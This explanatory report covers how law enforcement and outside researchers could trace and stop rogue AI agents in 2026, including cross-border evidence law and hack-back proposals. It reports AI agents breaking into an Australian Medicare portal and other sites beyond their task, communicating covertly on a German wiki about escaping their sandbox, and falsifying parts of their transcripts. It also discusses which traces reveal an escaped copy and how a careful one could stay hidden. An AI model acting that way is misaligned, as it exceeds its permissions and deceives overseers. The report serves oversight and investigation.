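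The **Second Additional Protocol** to the Budapest Convention would let police ask a provider in another country directly for a customer's identity. Governments could also use it to obtain data quickly when somebody's life or safety is in imminent danger. It needs five ratifications to take effect. Serbia and Japan were the first two to ratify it, and Hungary was the third, in February 2026 (Council of Europe, *Hungary became the third state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol*, 2026). Costa Rica was the fourth, according to CADE's *Costa Rica ratifies Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. The protocol would help with the Dutch router only if both the US and the Netherlands ratified it.

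The **CLOUD Act**, a 2018 US law, requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. If the second copy were running in an American cloud company's foreign data centre, a US warrant could require the company to hand over the data on its disk. The Act also lets the US make agreements under which each country's police can send orders directly to providers in the other. Agreements with the UK and Australia took effect in 2022 and 2024. In the first two years of the British agreement, UK authorities made more than 20,000 requests, nearly all for live interception, and US authorities made 63. The US has no such agreement with the Netherlands or Germany.

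**The EU's e-evidence rules.** Since 18 August 2026, authorities in nearly every EU country have been able to order a provider that offers services in the EU to produce stored data, even if the provider is based in another country. A German prosecutor investigating the wiki could order the Dutch internet provider to name the customer behind the router's IP address. To search the router, German police would have to send a European Investigation Order to the Dutch authorities, who would normally have 30 days to decide on it and another 90 to carry it out.

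The FBI can't issue EU orders, but it could work with German police who can. If the Ohio hosting company sells services in Europe, a German court could also order it to produce the contents of the disk. But the Stored Communications Act generally forbids the company to give customers' content to a foreign government, so the two laws would conflict. The company could give the German police the payment details and login addresses, just as it could give them to the developer.

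The **UN Convention against Cybercrime** could eventually include countries that reject the Budapest Convention, such as Russia, which first proposed the UN treaty. It is not yet in force because it needs 40 parties, according to UNODC, the UN's crime agency. The United Nations counted 71 states and the EU as signatories at the opening ceremony in October 2025, but signing does not make a country a party. In April 2026, Viet Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN convention against cybercrime* described Viet Nam as the third country to ratify. Russia planned to put the treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

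The UN Cybercrime Convention would do little for a remote search. It has no version of the consent rule in Article 32 of the Budapest Convention, and it expressly gives no country a right to use its powers on another's territory. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that governments failed in January 2026 to agree on rules for the conference that will oversee the treaty. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol, which Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees as an opening for Russia's efforts to control information.

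### Laws that let officials disrupt a machine

Some countries have passed laws that let officials enter or disrupt a computer to stop harm, as well as to collect evidence:

| | Japan: police powers under the 2025 active cyber defence laws | Australia: data disruption warrant (2021) | UK: police equipment interference warrant (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | An independent commission, or the police alone if there is no time, with notice afterwards | A judge or a member of an administrative tribunal | A chief constable and a judicial commissioner |
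| What officials must show | The computer is involved in an attack, and there is an urgent need to prevent serious harm to life, health or property | Reasonable suspicion of an offence, usually one carrying at least three years, and that disrupting data would substantially help to frustrate it | It is necessary and proportionate to prevent or detect serious crime, or to prevent death or injury |
| Machines abroad | Yes, after consulting the foreign minister | Only with the other country's consent, unless the data's location is unknown | Yes, if officers carry out the work from the British Islands |
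| Human culprit | Not expressly required | Somebody must be suspected of an offence, but police need not know who | Needed for serious crime, but not for preventing death or injury |

Where these laws cover machines abroad, they protect officers only under their own country's law.

Japan's police powers fit a rogue AI best, because they apply to harmful traffic or a harmful program, whoever is behind it. Parliament passed the laws in May 2025, and the powers to enter and neutralise computers had to take effect by November 2026. The prime minister can also order the armed forces to act against especially sophisticated attacks on important systems, but that power covers organised and planned acts by someone outside Japan, so it would be hard to apply to a copy of an AI with no human or government behind it. The police powers require a risk of serious harm, so a copy that quietly rented a server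 would probably not meet that test either.

Australia's warrant works more like those used in ordinary criminal investigations. It lets the federal police or the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission add, copy, delete or alter data to disrupt a crime, so it could cover deleting a model's weights. If an AI escaped on its own, police would have to suspect that a person had committed a related offence, such as stealing the card the AI used. Parliament set the power to expire in September 2026, after five years, so police can use it now only if Parliament has extended it.

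The British warrant authorises interference to obtain information, so it is of limited use for deletion. Police who only wanted to wipe the weights would probably need a separate authorisation to interfere with property, which is available only in cases of serious crime.

### Australia examines its own server

A government needs none of these powers to examine its own computers. On 18 June 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's research team set an internal model to research public spending on medicine. Websites repeatedly blocked its agent, which then got into a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 24 September that a forensic investigation was under way, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. One aim was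 to find out which other government systems the agent had affected.

The investigators did not need a warrant or US help, because the portal belonged to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. They could also check OpenAI's account. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails the government gave to parliament, quotes OpenAI's first message, in which the company said that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and that the company had found no evidence of access to personal information. Albanese said Services Australia had also reported that the agent wrote files to an internal server, and that investigators were looking into this further. The investigators had found no evidence of a broader compromise of the agency's network.

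The investigation started late because Services Australia did not know about the intrusion. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September. It sent the email to an address for tips from the public, and staff first saw it on 11 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Evidence can be lost during delays like this because many organisations delete detailed logs within weeks. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

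OpenAI, in the US, held the records of the agent's instructions and reasoning, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. If it had refused, Australian police would probably have needed mutual legal assistance to get them, because the CLOUD Act agreement mainly covers data that providers hold for their users, not a company's own research logs.

Albanese also said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* required a review led by the prime minister's department to consider whether existing offences were sufficient. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and published them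 on 10 November, but did not publish the review's findings.

One recommendation is to consider making it an offence for a company that develops a model to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by the model. This would give Australian police a crime to investigate even if nobody intended the intrusion, and a basis for asking other countries for evidence. However, a country that insists on dual criminality could refuse unless it had a similar offence.

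### The copy in the country that does not cooperate

If the second copy is running in a country that ignores US requests, investigators can still learn a good deal about it from evidence held elsewhere. The Ohio server may hold messages from the copy, and companies in cooperative countries may have records of its payments or connections. Network operators outside the country can also block the copy's addresses without entering any machine there. Gruetzemacher lists isolating networks and denying an AI computing power among the possible responses to a serious loss of control. But blocking its addresses leaves the copy running, and it could get around the block by hacking another router.

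A government that wanted to go further would need a justification under international law for entering the foreign server. One possibility is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's violation. A rogue AI's attack is not in itself a violation by the country where the server is. But in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate the rights of other states. If the US told the country where the copy was and what it was attacking, and the country did nothing, the US could argue that the country had violated this duty. Governments disagree about how far the duty applies to cyberattacks.

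The other possible justification is necessity, which does not require the other country to have done anything wrong. A group of experts advising the Japanese government suggested it in 2024 as a basis for operations against servers abroad. The action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other country. Stopping a copy of the AI that was shutting down hospitals might qualify, but entering a server to collect evidence, or to delete a copy that was doing nothing harmful, almost certainly would not.

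Even an uncooperative government may want a rogue AI off its networks, and its police could search the server under their own law. But to ask for help, the US would have to reveal where the copy is, and the government could then keep the weights for itself.

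## Who has been able to trace rogue agents, and do the police have the capacity?

People with no legal power to demand information did much of the tracing in 2026. They found OpenAI's agents on dozens of websites by reading public pages and logs. Three other outsiders read OpenAI's internal records at the company's invitation. Their work is the best evidence of what an investigator can learn without a warrant, a subpoena or a login to somebody else's server, although nobody has yet had to trace an escaped copy.

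### The German wiki

After the attack on Hugging Face, four researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety nonprofit, searched the open internet for other agents. According to Willison, they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website agents might be able to write to. Its answer included old wikis, and in late August the researchers found DSEwiki.

The agents had started posting links there on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator removed what he took for spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, stopped on 22 June and returned briefly on 1 and 2 July. They made about 18,000 posts in total according to collusion.wiki, slightly more than early press reports gave. They used 3,700 names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

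The researchers had several reasons to think the agents were OpenAI's. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half of the agents chose names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Public server logs pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly after the episode. The names are weak evidence on their own because anyone can use them, and so is the link to Azure, which has many customers. The visits are harder to explain unless OpenAI had recognised its own agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

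The researchers could read what the agents posted but not their instructions or private reasoning, so they had to guess at some of what the agents had done. An investigator also needs to know what to look for. The moderator had seen the posts three months before the researchers did but had no reason to think they came from an AI company's tests.

### The volunteers

Within hours after the report was published, other people were finding more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the wiki data to his AI agent and told it to search elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, an online volunteer group that found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. The volunteers found only a handful of posts on most of the sites, and they could not link most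 of the new sites to any company.

By 9 September, six sets of investigators had each found more than ten new sites, but their totals differed. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, counted 18, and the Nightingale researchers had credible reports of 23. "We have no idea how much is out there," said Sydney Von Arx, who led the Nightingale group. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that many investigators searched for identical strings of text, similar usernames or the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. This method works well if agents copy messages from one site to another, but it would miss an agent that worked alone or wrote something different each time.

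Nolan reports that Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found the agents' requests for FBI crime figures logged on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. The log included somebody's access key, which the university probably didn't intend to publish. Reading such a page is very unlikely to break US hacking law, but trying the key would raise the same problems as using a stolen password.

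The volunteers might have been able to answer some of their questions from private records. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts six of the affected wikis. He told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him and declined to say whether he had spoken to the authorities.

### Older traces and failed break-ins

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, found that agents had been active months before the wiki posts. It searched the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that opens web links and publishes a report on each one. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the activity back to at least 6 March, with weaker evidence from November 2025. In May and June the agents tried to hack three providers of public data, including an Australian government health institute.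 The researchers linked two of these attempts to the agents on the German wiki because the targets, tactics and timing matched.

None of the three attempts seems to have succeeded, but the researchers could not rule out that one did, because urlquery.net also runs private scans that outsiders can't see.

A week later Transluce published findings from a second source, the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June, including one crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all of these fitted a question about school counsellors in a public test set made by Google, so the agents were probably trying to answer it. In a similar case involving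 Canada's national archives, the researchers were not confident enough to name OpenAI.

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, spent 48 hours examining the same kind of public data and found that agents had accessed data from 55 websites between March and 20 September (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). As far as the company could tell, all the data that agents obtained from systems still under development was public. But Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that some records were erased or inaccessible, so public evidence could not rule out access to sensitive data. A website's operator could check its own logs if it still had them.

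### A fleet on Tencent's cloud

Most of these investigations examined agents that had already stopped. In October a group of volunteers found some that were still running. Between 28 September and 8 October, agents on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud tried more than 2,600 times to get data from Amap, a mapping service owned by its rival Alibaba. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) traced the agents' code to a closed test environment on Tencent's cloud that looked like part of the company's own AI infrastructure.

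The volunteers published a preliminary report on 4 October, and soon found a message suggesting that the agents had read it. They then added an offer to fetch data from the web to the report, in text that only an AI would notice. Several agents used the service, and the volunteers asked them questions in return. One agent said that it was running in a Tencent environment but refused, for security reasons, to give technical details such as which processes were running. The volunteers believe they were the first outsiders to communicate with a running fleet of rogue agents.

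An agent's answers are useful leads but poor proof. Some agents in this fleet called themselves Claude, Anthropic's model, but Eicher and colleagues think they were probably wrong. The volunteers had also asked one agent to run commands that describe the computer it was on. It is unclear whether this, or leaving a note for the copy in Ohio, counts as unauthorised access. Publishing early is also risky, because an escaped copy that read about itself might move.

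### Inside OpenAI

Of these investigations, only the review by METR and Redwood Research had access to the agents' reasoning. Its three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. The company invited them back twice in August, partly because they had complained about gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total. Wijk and colleagues eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that around 1,200 agents had exchanged.

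With this access, they could study why the agents acted as they did. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated program would score their test, not to steal the answers. Someone reading only Hugging Face's logs could have guessed this but would have struggled to prove it. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although all the changes they saw were small. An investigator therefore can't assume that a developer's logs are accurate, even if the developer is honest.

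The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI limited the period under investigation to 26 June to 13 July. The scope also excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, which continued after 13 July, according to Redwood Research. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings of OpenAI's internal investigation, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike.

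Critics thought that these terms made real independence impossible. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan (*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026) that groups such as METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate. Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about wording and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. The review was worth having, because their report contains a good deal that OpenAI might have preferred to keep quiet, but it did not replace an investigation by someone who could choose what to look at.

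OpenAI may also have limited how far its own staff could investigate. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more widely at what the company's agents were doing but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation.

### Which traces are public

In June 2026, before most of these discoveries, Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect an AI beyond human control. The table covers eight of the twelve traces they listed and shows who usually holds each one, how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal.

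| Trace | Who usually holds it | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat transcripts in which users report bad behaviour | Public, if users share them | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | Whoever receives the work | High | High |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | Public | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | Public | High | Medium |
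| Habits, such as favourite domain names, cloud companies or phrases | Partly public | Medium | Medium |
| Connections to companies that run AI models for customers | Network operators and AI providers | Medium | High |
| Round-the-clock activity at an inhuman pace | Websites and network operators | Medium | Low |
| Unexpected connections, or copying from one server to another | Cloud and hosting companies | Low, or high with regulatory access | High |

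The volunteers mainly searched for repeated names and phrases. This method is closest to the row on habits, which the study rated only medium. The method worked better than that rating suggests, probably because thousands of agents were doing similar tasks and leaving notes for one another.

The last row matters most for an escaped copy. If the copy in Ohio started renting servers from other companies, those companies would have the payment, login and network traffic data that could reveal it, but outsiders would see very little. One of the specialists thought companies were "deeply unlikely" to share such data voluntarily and that only regulation would change this.

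Several specialists recommended watching for connections to the companies that run leading AI models, and one called this the most reliable method available. An agent that rents access to a model has to contact the company that runs it each time it uses the model. Millions of ordinary programs do the same, so a connection alone is weak evidence of a rogue agent. The AI company can see which account is making the requests and what they contain, which an outsider watching the network normally can't.

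### If the weights were on private hardware

A copy of the weights running on a thief's own machines wouldn't need to contact an AI company. There would also be no hosting company to produce a customer record or switch the server off. Bollinger and colleagues say such a system would leave almost no outside traces. The best evidence would be on the machines themselves, which police would have to find and then get a warrant to search.

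The hardware needed to run a stolen model is a partial obstacle for the thief. One specialist estimated that a leading model needs at least eight to sixteen specialised AI chips, and that some designs need 72 or more. Few households have that many, so most thieves would probably have to rent them. A company or government with its own data centre would not, and smaller models need far fewer.

The copy's online activity might still reveal it. If it sent emails, posted on a wiki or broke into a router, the people affected could report it, and those reports might be the only outside sign that it existed. A copy that only answered its thief's questions might leave no outside trace.

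### How many investigators do the police have?

Police can demand the records that volunteers can't get, but they have many other cases. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints reporting nearly $21 billion in losses, up from about 860,000 complaints and $16.6 billion in 2024. Most were about fraud, not computer break-ins. The FBI has roughly 13,000 agents, so even if all of them worked only on these complaints, each would have more than 70 a year.

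The number who work on computer crime is much smaller, but the FBI's budget does not show it clearly because it is divided by broad mission. In January 2024 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress that China's hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if those staff worked only on China. Figures that Senator Mark Warner released in October 2025 showed nearly a quarter of FBI agents assigned to immigration enforcement. The White House's 2026 budget request proposed cutting $545 million from the FBI's funding of about $10.7 billion.

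The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American organisations defend their networks, shrank from about 3,400 employees to about 2,400 during 2025. It can't search computers or arrest anyone, but it often helps victims work out what happened. It can also subpoena internet providers for the names of customers with vulnerable equipment, but only for systems related to critical infrastructure. Congress excluded home routers, so CISA could not use this power to identify the Dutch household in the running case, even if it were in the US.

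Demand for specialist investigators has also risen. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked increase since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. On 5 December, the FBI warned that such campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported. These cases need the same specialists as a rogue AI case would, and they are easier to prioritise because they have human suspects and obvious victims.

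Governments also employ people who understand AI models, but mostly outside the police. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. In 2025 it published tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself. That year it also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police. The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. Congress allotted its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. Both bodies test models, largely through voluntary agreements with developers, and neither has police powers.

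If an escape were confirmed, the FBI would probably find the staff, and could borrow experts from these institutes or the developer. It would have to be careful about using the developer's help, since it might also need to investigate the company. The shortage would do more harm earlier, when nobody knows what has happened. If the wiki's moderator had complained to the police in June about strange edits on a dormant website, it is hard to imagine an investigator having time to look.

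### Detection and warrants

A judge can approve a search warrant by phone within hours, but remote operations take longer to prepare. In the Exchange case, the FBI obtained its warrant 38 days after Microsoft revealed the hacking campaign on 2 March 2021. In the PlugX case, the first US warrant came about eleven months after Sekoia took over the program's control address. Both operations involved many victims, and serving a warrant on one hosting company in Ohio would take the FBI much less time.

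In most of the 2026 incidents, it took longer than 38 days for the victim or the public to find out:

| Incident | Began | AI's owner knew | Victim or public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of Anthropic's intrusions | April | Late July | 27 July, about three months later |
| German wiki | 24 May | Possibly 21 June | 4 September, 15 weeks later |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Unknown | 25 September, 14 weeks later |
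| Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 11 September, 12 weeks later |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | By 16 July, within 5 days |
| Agents on Tencent's cloud | 28 September | Unknown | 4 October, 6 days later |

The dates for the German wiki are when OpenAI-linked addresses first visited and when the researchers published. Regulators may have known before the public did. Nolan reports that the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when.

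Faster warrants would have made little difference in the four slow cases, since nobody outside the AI company knew there was anything to search for. Even after someone knew, a large police operation could still have been too slow. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days and the main activity on the wiki about four weeks, while volunteers observed the Tencent fleet for eleven days. An escaped copy might keep running for months, which would give police more time but also let the copy spread further.

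### Good methods or careless agents?

One reading of this record is that lawful methods work well and that investigators mostly need better access to providers' records. Outsiders found a great deal, and did so without logging in to anyone's private systems, as far as their reports show. OpenAI confirmed their most important attribution. When they got stuck, it was often because they could not tell who was running the agents. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists two cases from October with the model and operator unknown. The cloud company that hosted those agents could probably have named the customer. In the US, it could lawfully have given private researchers the non-content records, so the obstacle there is more a lack of incentive than a legal ban.

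Alternatively, outsiders may have caught only careless agents. Many of the agents on the German wiki put OpenAI's name in their own, and others left thousands of tagged requests in a public archive. Agents that worked alone and wrote nothing in public would not be in any of these datasets, so the number of discoveries is a poor guide to how many agents the volunteers missed. The falsified transcripts show that some agents did try to hide what they had done, though from a scoring program rather than the police.

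The first reading better explains what held investigators back in 2026. The second is a good reason not to expect the same success with an escaped copy, which might have no other agents to leave notes for and strong reasons to stay quiet. Victims can't be relied on to raise the alarm either. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs.

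Better access to providers would help investigators find a careful copy only if the provider or somebody else had noticed something worth checking. A hosting company that looked for customers paying with stolen cards and running AI chips day and night might find the server in Ohio without knowing that a model was missing. The power to enter other people's computers would help much less, because an investigator would not yet know which computer to enter.

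## Should private companies be allowed to break into systems in response?

In the US, a private company that enters someone else's computer without permission is probably committing a crime, even if it knows which computer to investigate. Supporters of hack-back want an exception for victims of intrusions, or for companies working for them. Congress has considered several bills but passed none. In August 2026, however, President Trump ordered the government to set up a programme in which companies would break into foreign criminals' computers under federal direction.

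### Baker and Kerr

The main arguments on both sides appear in 2012 blog posts by Stewart Baker, a former official at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security, and Orin Kerr, a former computer crime prosecutor. *The Hackback Debate*, by Baker, Kerr and Volokh, collects the posts.

After researchers found security flaws in the tools hackers use to control other people's machines, Baker argued that a victim could exploit one while the hacker was connected and trace the connection back towards the hacker's own computer. He wanted victims to gather information this way, not to wreck machines. He doubted that the government had enough skilled people to wait inside every large company's networks, and thought that neither the companies nor privacy campaigners would want them there. Companies could instead hire their own defenders, who would be ready to act while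 the hacker was still online.

Kerr thought this was plainly illegal. He argued that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act works like a law against trespass, so the owner of a computer decides who may enter it. On that view, a victim may not break into a computer to recover data, just as someone may not break into a neighbour's house to recover a baseball glove the neighbour borrowed. Baker, in *The Legality of Counterhacking*, answered that more than one person can have rights in a computer. He pointed out that the Act defines exceeding authorized access by reference to information a person is not "entitled" to obtain, and argued that victims are entitled to follow their stolen data. But that definition applies to people who already have permission to use the computer, as the Supreme Court later confirmed in *Van Buren*, so it gives little help to a victim who has none.

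Kerr also asked who else could claim such a right. He thought Baker's theory would let copyright owners search the computers of anyone they suspected of piracy. Baker replied that courts could require probable cause, let victims collect evidence but not harm third parties, and distinguish copying a song from a campaign of espionage. These limits are sensible, but none is in the Act, and Kerr answered that Congress would have to write them.

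Baker's hardest case was a hacker working through someone else's computer. He argued that the owner had already lost control of the machine, so a victim who looked there for evidence would do little further harm and might discover hundreds of other victims. That is a fairly good argument for reading a log, but a poor one for doing anything that might crash the machine. Baker accepted that his defence would fail if a victim damaged a third party's computer. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who thought courts might recognise a right to defend property online, asked what would happen if the hijacked computer belonged to a hospital or an emergency call centre.

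Mistakes are likely because internet traffic reveals only the last computer it passed through. In *The Hackback Debate*, Kerr describes a "bankshot" attack, in which somebody who wants to harm a company attacks other people through its computers and waits for the victims to hit back at the company. Baker's method would avoid some of these mistakes, since it follows a live connection instead of trusting an address. But it depends on the hacker using a tool with a known flaw, and if the law permitted hack-back, companies with cruder methods would try it too.

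### What the bills would have allowed

The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, tried to address some of these objections. It would have exempted markers that report their location, provided that the marker started on the defender's computer, an intruder took it, and it did not destroy data or open a way into the intruder's machine. Under this exemption, a developer could have used most of the markers in step 4 of the running case with much less risk.

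Another part would have let the victim of a persistent intrusion enter the attacker's computer to gather information. The victim could have done so only to identify the attacker for the authorities, disrupt the intrusion or study the attacker's behaviour. As Stener explains in *Delegating Hacking Back* (2026), the victim would first have had to notify an FBI-led task force and wait for the FBI to acknowledge the notice, but would not have needed its approval. The notice had to name the target and describe how the victim would preserve evidence and avoid damaging intermediary computers. The bill would have protected victims only from prosecution, so anyone they harmed could still have sued.

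The bill came closer to Kerr's position than to Baker's on hijacked machines. It did not protect intrusive access to an intermediary's computer, so it would not have protected the developer for entering the Dutch router, even before considering Dutch law. Its protection for entering the Ohio server is less clear, because a machine under the attacker's primary control did not count as an intermediary. But the bill defined an attacker as "a person or an entity", which an AI probably isn't. And if the model copied itself out of its developer's network, the developer may not have been the victim of an intrusion.

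The bill never got out of committee. It reserved hack-back for "qualified defenders" without defining them. According to Stener, Rob Joyce, once Trump's top cybersecurity adviser, expected even a narrow permission to lead to "unqualified actors bringing risk to themselves, their targets, and their governments". Keith Alexander, a former director of the NSA, argued that hack-back could start wars. Graves compared his proposal to a neighbourhood watch that would help the police work faster, but hack-back involves entering other people's systems, and members of a neighbourhood watch don't enter houses.

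Later bills relied on the letter of marque, a government licence for a private ship to attack and capture enemy vessels. The Constitution lets Congress grant these letters. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill to license private operators to pursue foreign cybercriminals, according to his office's *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act to Combat Foreign Scam Syndicates* (2025). Operators would have to post a security bond before receiving a letter, according to LegiPlex's *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (2025).

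Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced a similar bill on 15 July 2026. In his office's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), Lee says the bill would let "American digital privateers" raid cartels, cybercriminals and foreign adversaries. According to ComplexDiscovery's *A program that does not exist yet…*, licensed companies could seize assets and be paid bounties out of the proceeds, and the bill would bar lawsuits over the conduct it authorises. The companies would have to post bonds and keep logs.

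Bounties would give companies a reason to chase ransomware gangs, which hold a lot of money, but little reason to look for an inconspicuous copy of somebody else's model. The protection from lawsuits would be valuable in the US but would not bind a Dutch court.

### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

Trump's 2026 memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, does not let companies hack on their own initiative. A company that joins the memorandum's programme may gather leads from other businesses and government agencies, and then propose an operation. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every proposal and give written approval and direction before anyone acts.

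The directors can approve two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, the company secretly enters a system without its owner's authorization to collect information. In an effects operation, the company disrupts, alters or destroys systems or data. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

The memorandum also sets conditions for the companies:

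- They must pass vetting of their technical skill, track record, staff and security, and sign a contract with one of the two departments.
- The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks the contract.
- A company that finds it has gone beyond what the directors approved must stop, limit the data it keeps and immediately notify the centre that runs the programme. This includes unintentionally targeting a US person, a system in the US or a system that a US person controls.
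- The government must evaluate each company at least once a year.

This goes further than the administration had suggested earlier in 2026. CyberScoop reported at the time that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told an audience he was not talking about companies running an offensive campaign.

Government review partly addresses Kerr's worry about mistakes, because officials can compare a proposed target with what the police and intelligence agencies know. But under the memorandum, they are to assume that a foreign group is not part of a government unless clear intelligence shows it is. In Russia, criminal hackers are hard to distinguish from the government, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program*. A company could therefore accidentally attack a foreign intelligence service. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that badly calibrated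 operations could escalate the cyber campaigns that US adversaries run with criminals.

Nikita Shah and Emily Harding, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, support the programme because companies could add speed and scale, and some have intelligence capabilities close to a state's. But in CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, they note that distinguishing criminals from governments could take months of intelligence work, by which time the chance to act may have passed. So the checks that make private hacking safer could also remove much of its speed, which was one reason to allow it.

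Opponents also worry about oversight. Military commanders have to notify Congress of offensive cyber operations, but contractors' executives do not, according to an article in Lawfare. The memorandum requires companies to report to the government, but a classified annex will govern much of the programme's workflow.

The operating procedures were due around 11 October. On 15 October the administration was still preparing the programme and looking for people to lead it, and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies, according to DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026). The directors' first report to the White House is due around 8 February 2027. Neither the procedures nor the report has to be public, so the programme could start without outsiders knowing.

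### Does the exception for police cover their contractors?

The memorandum defines a surveillance operation as one that involves "accessing such information systems without authorization", which is very close to the wording of the basic offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It also orders the programme to obey that Act. Because a presidential memorandum can't change a statute, a company can carry out such an operation without breaking the Act only if the Act's exception for authorised law enforcement and intelligence work covers contractors.

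The idea that a company might act under the government's authority goes back at least to a 2013 podcast by Baker and Kerr. Stener argues that courts have begun to accept it, relying mainly on *Naicom v. Dish Network*. Naicom, a Puerto Rican broadcaster, accused Dish and another company of conspiring with federal agents to steal its technology during searches of its premises. In 2024 a judge dismissed the hacking claim, partly because the companies' conduct was authorised investigative activity under search warrants. An appeals court affirmed the decision in December 2025 and refused a request to write an opinion.

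*Naicom* supports the programme, but the judge relied on the search warrants, and most operations under the memorandum would have written approval from officials but no warrant. Stener's other case, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, adds little support. The judge there declined at an early stage to rule out the defence for NSO, an Israeli spyware company, but later ruled against NSO.

The memorandum also leaves unclear who would perform the break-ins. It describes participating companies as conducting operations, but lets the two directors approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments". If government employees do the hacking and companies only find targets and build tools, the companies face much less legal risk. Lawyers at Wiley Rein considered the question unresolved two days after Trump signed the memorandum, according to ComplexDiscovery.

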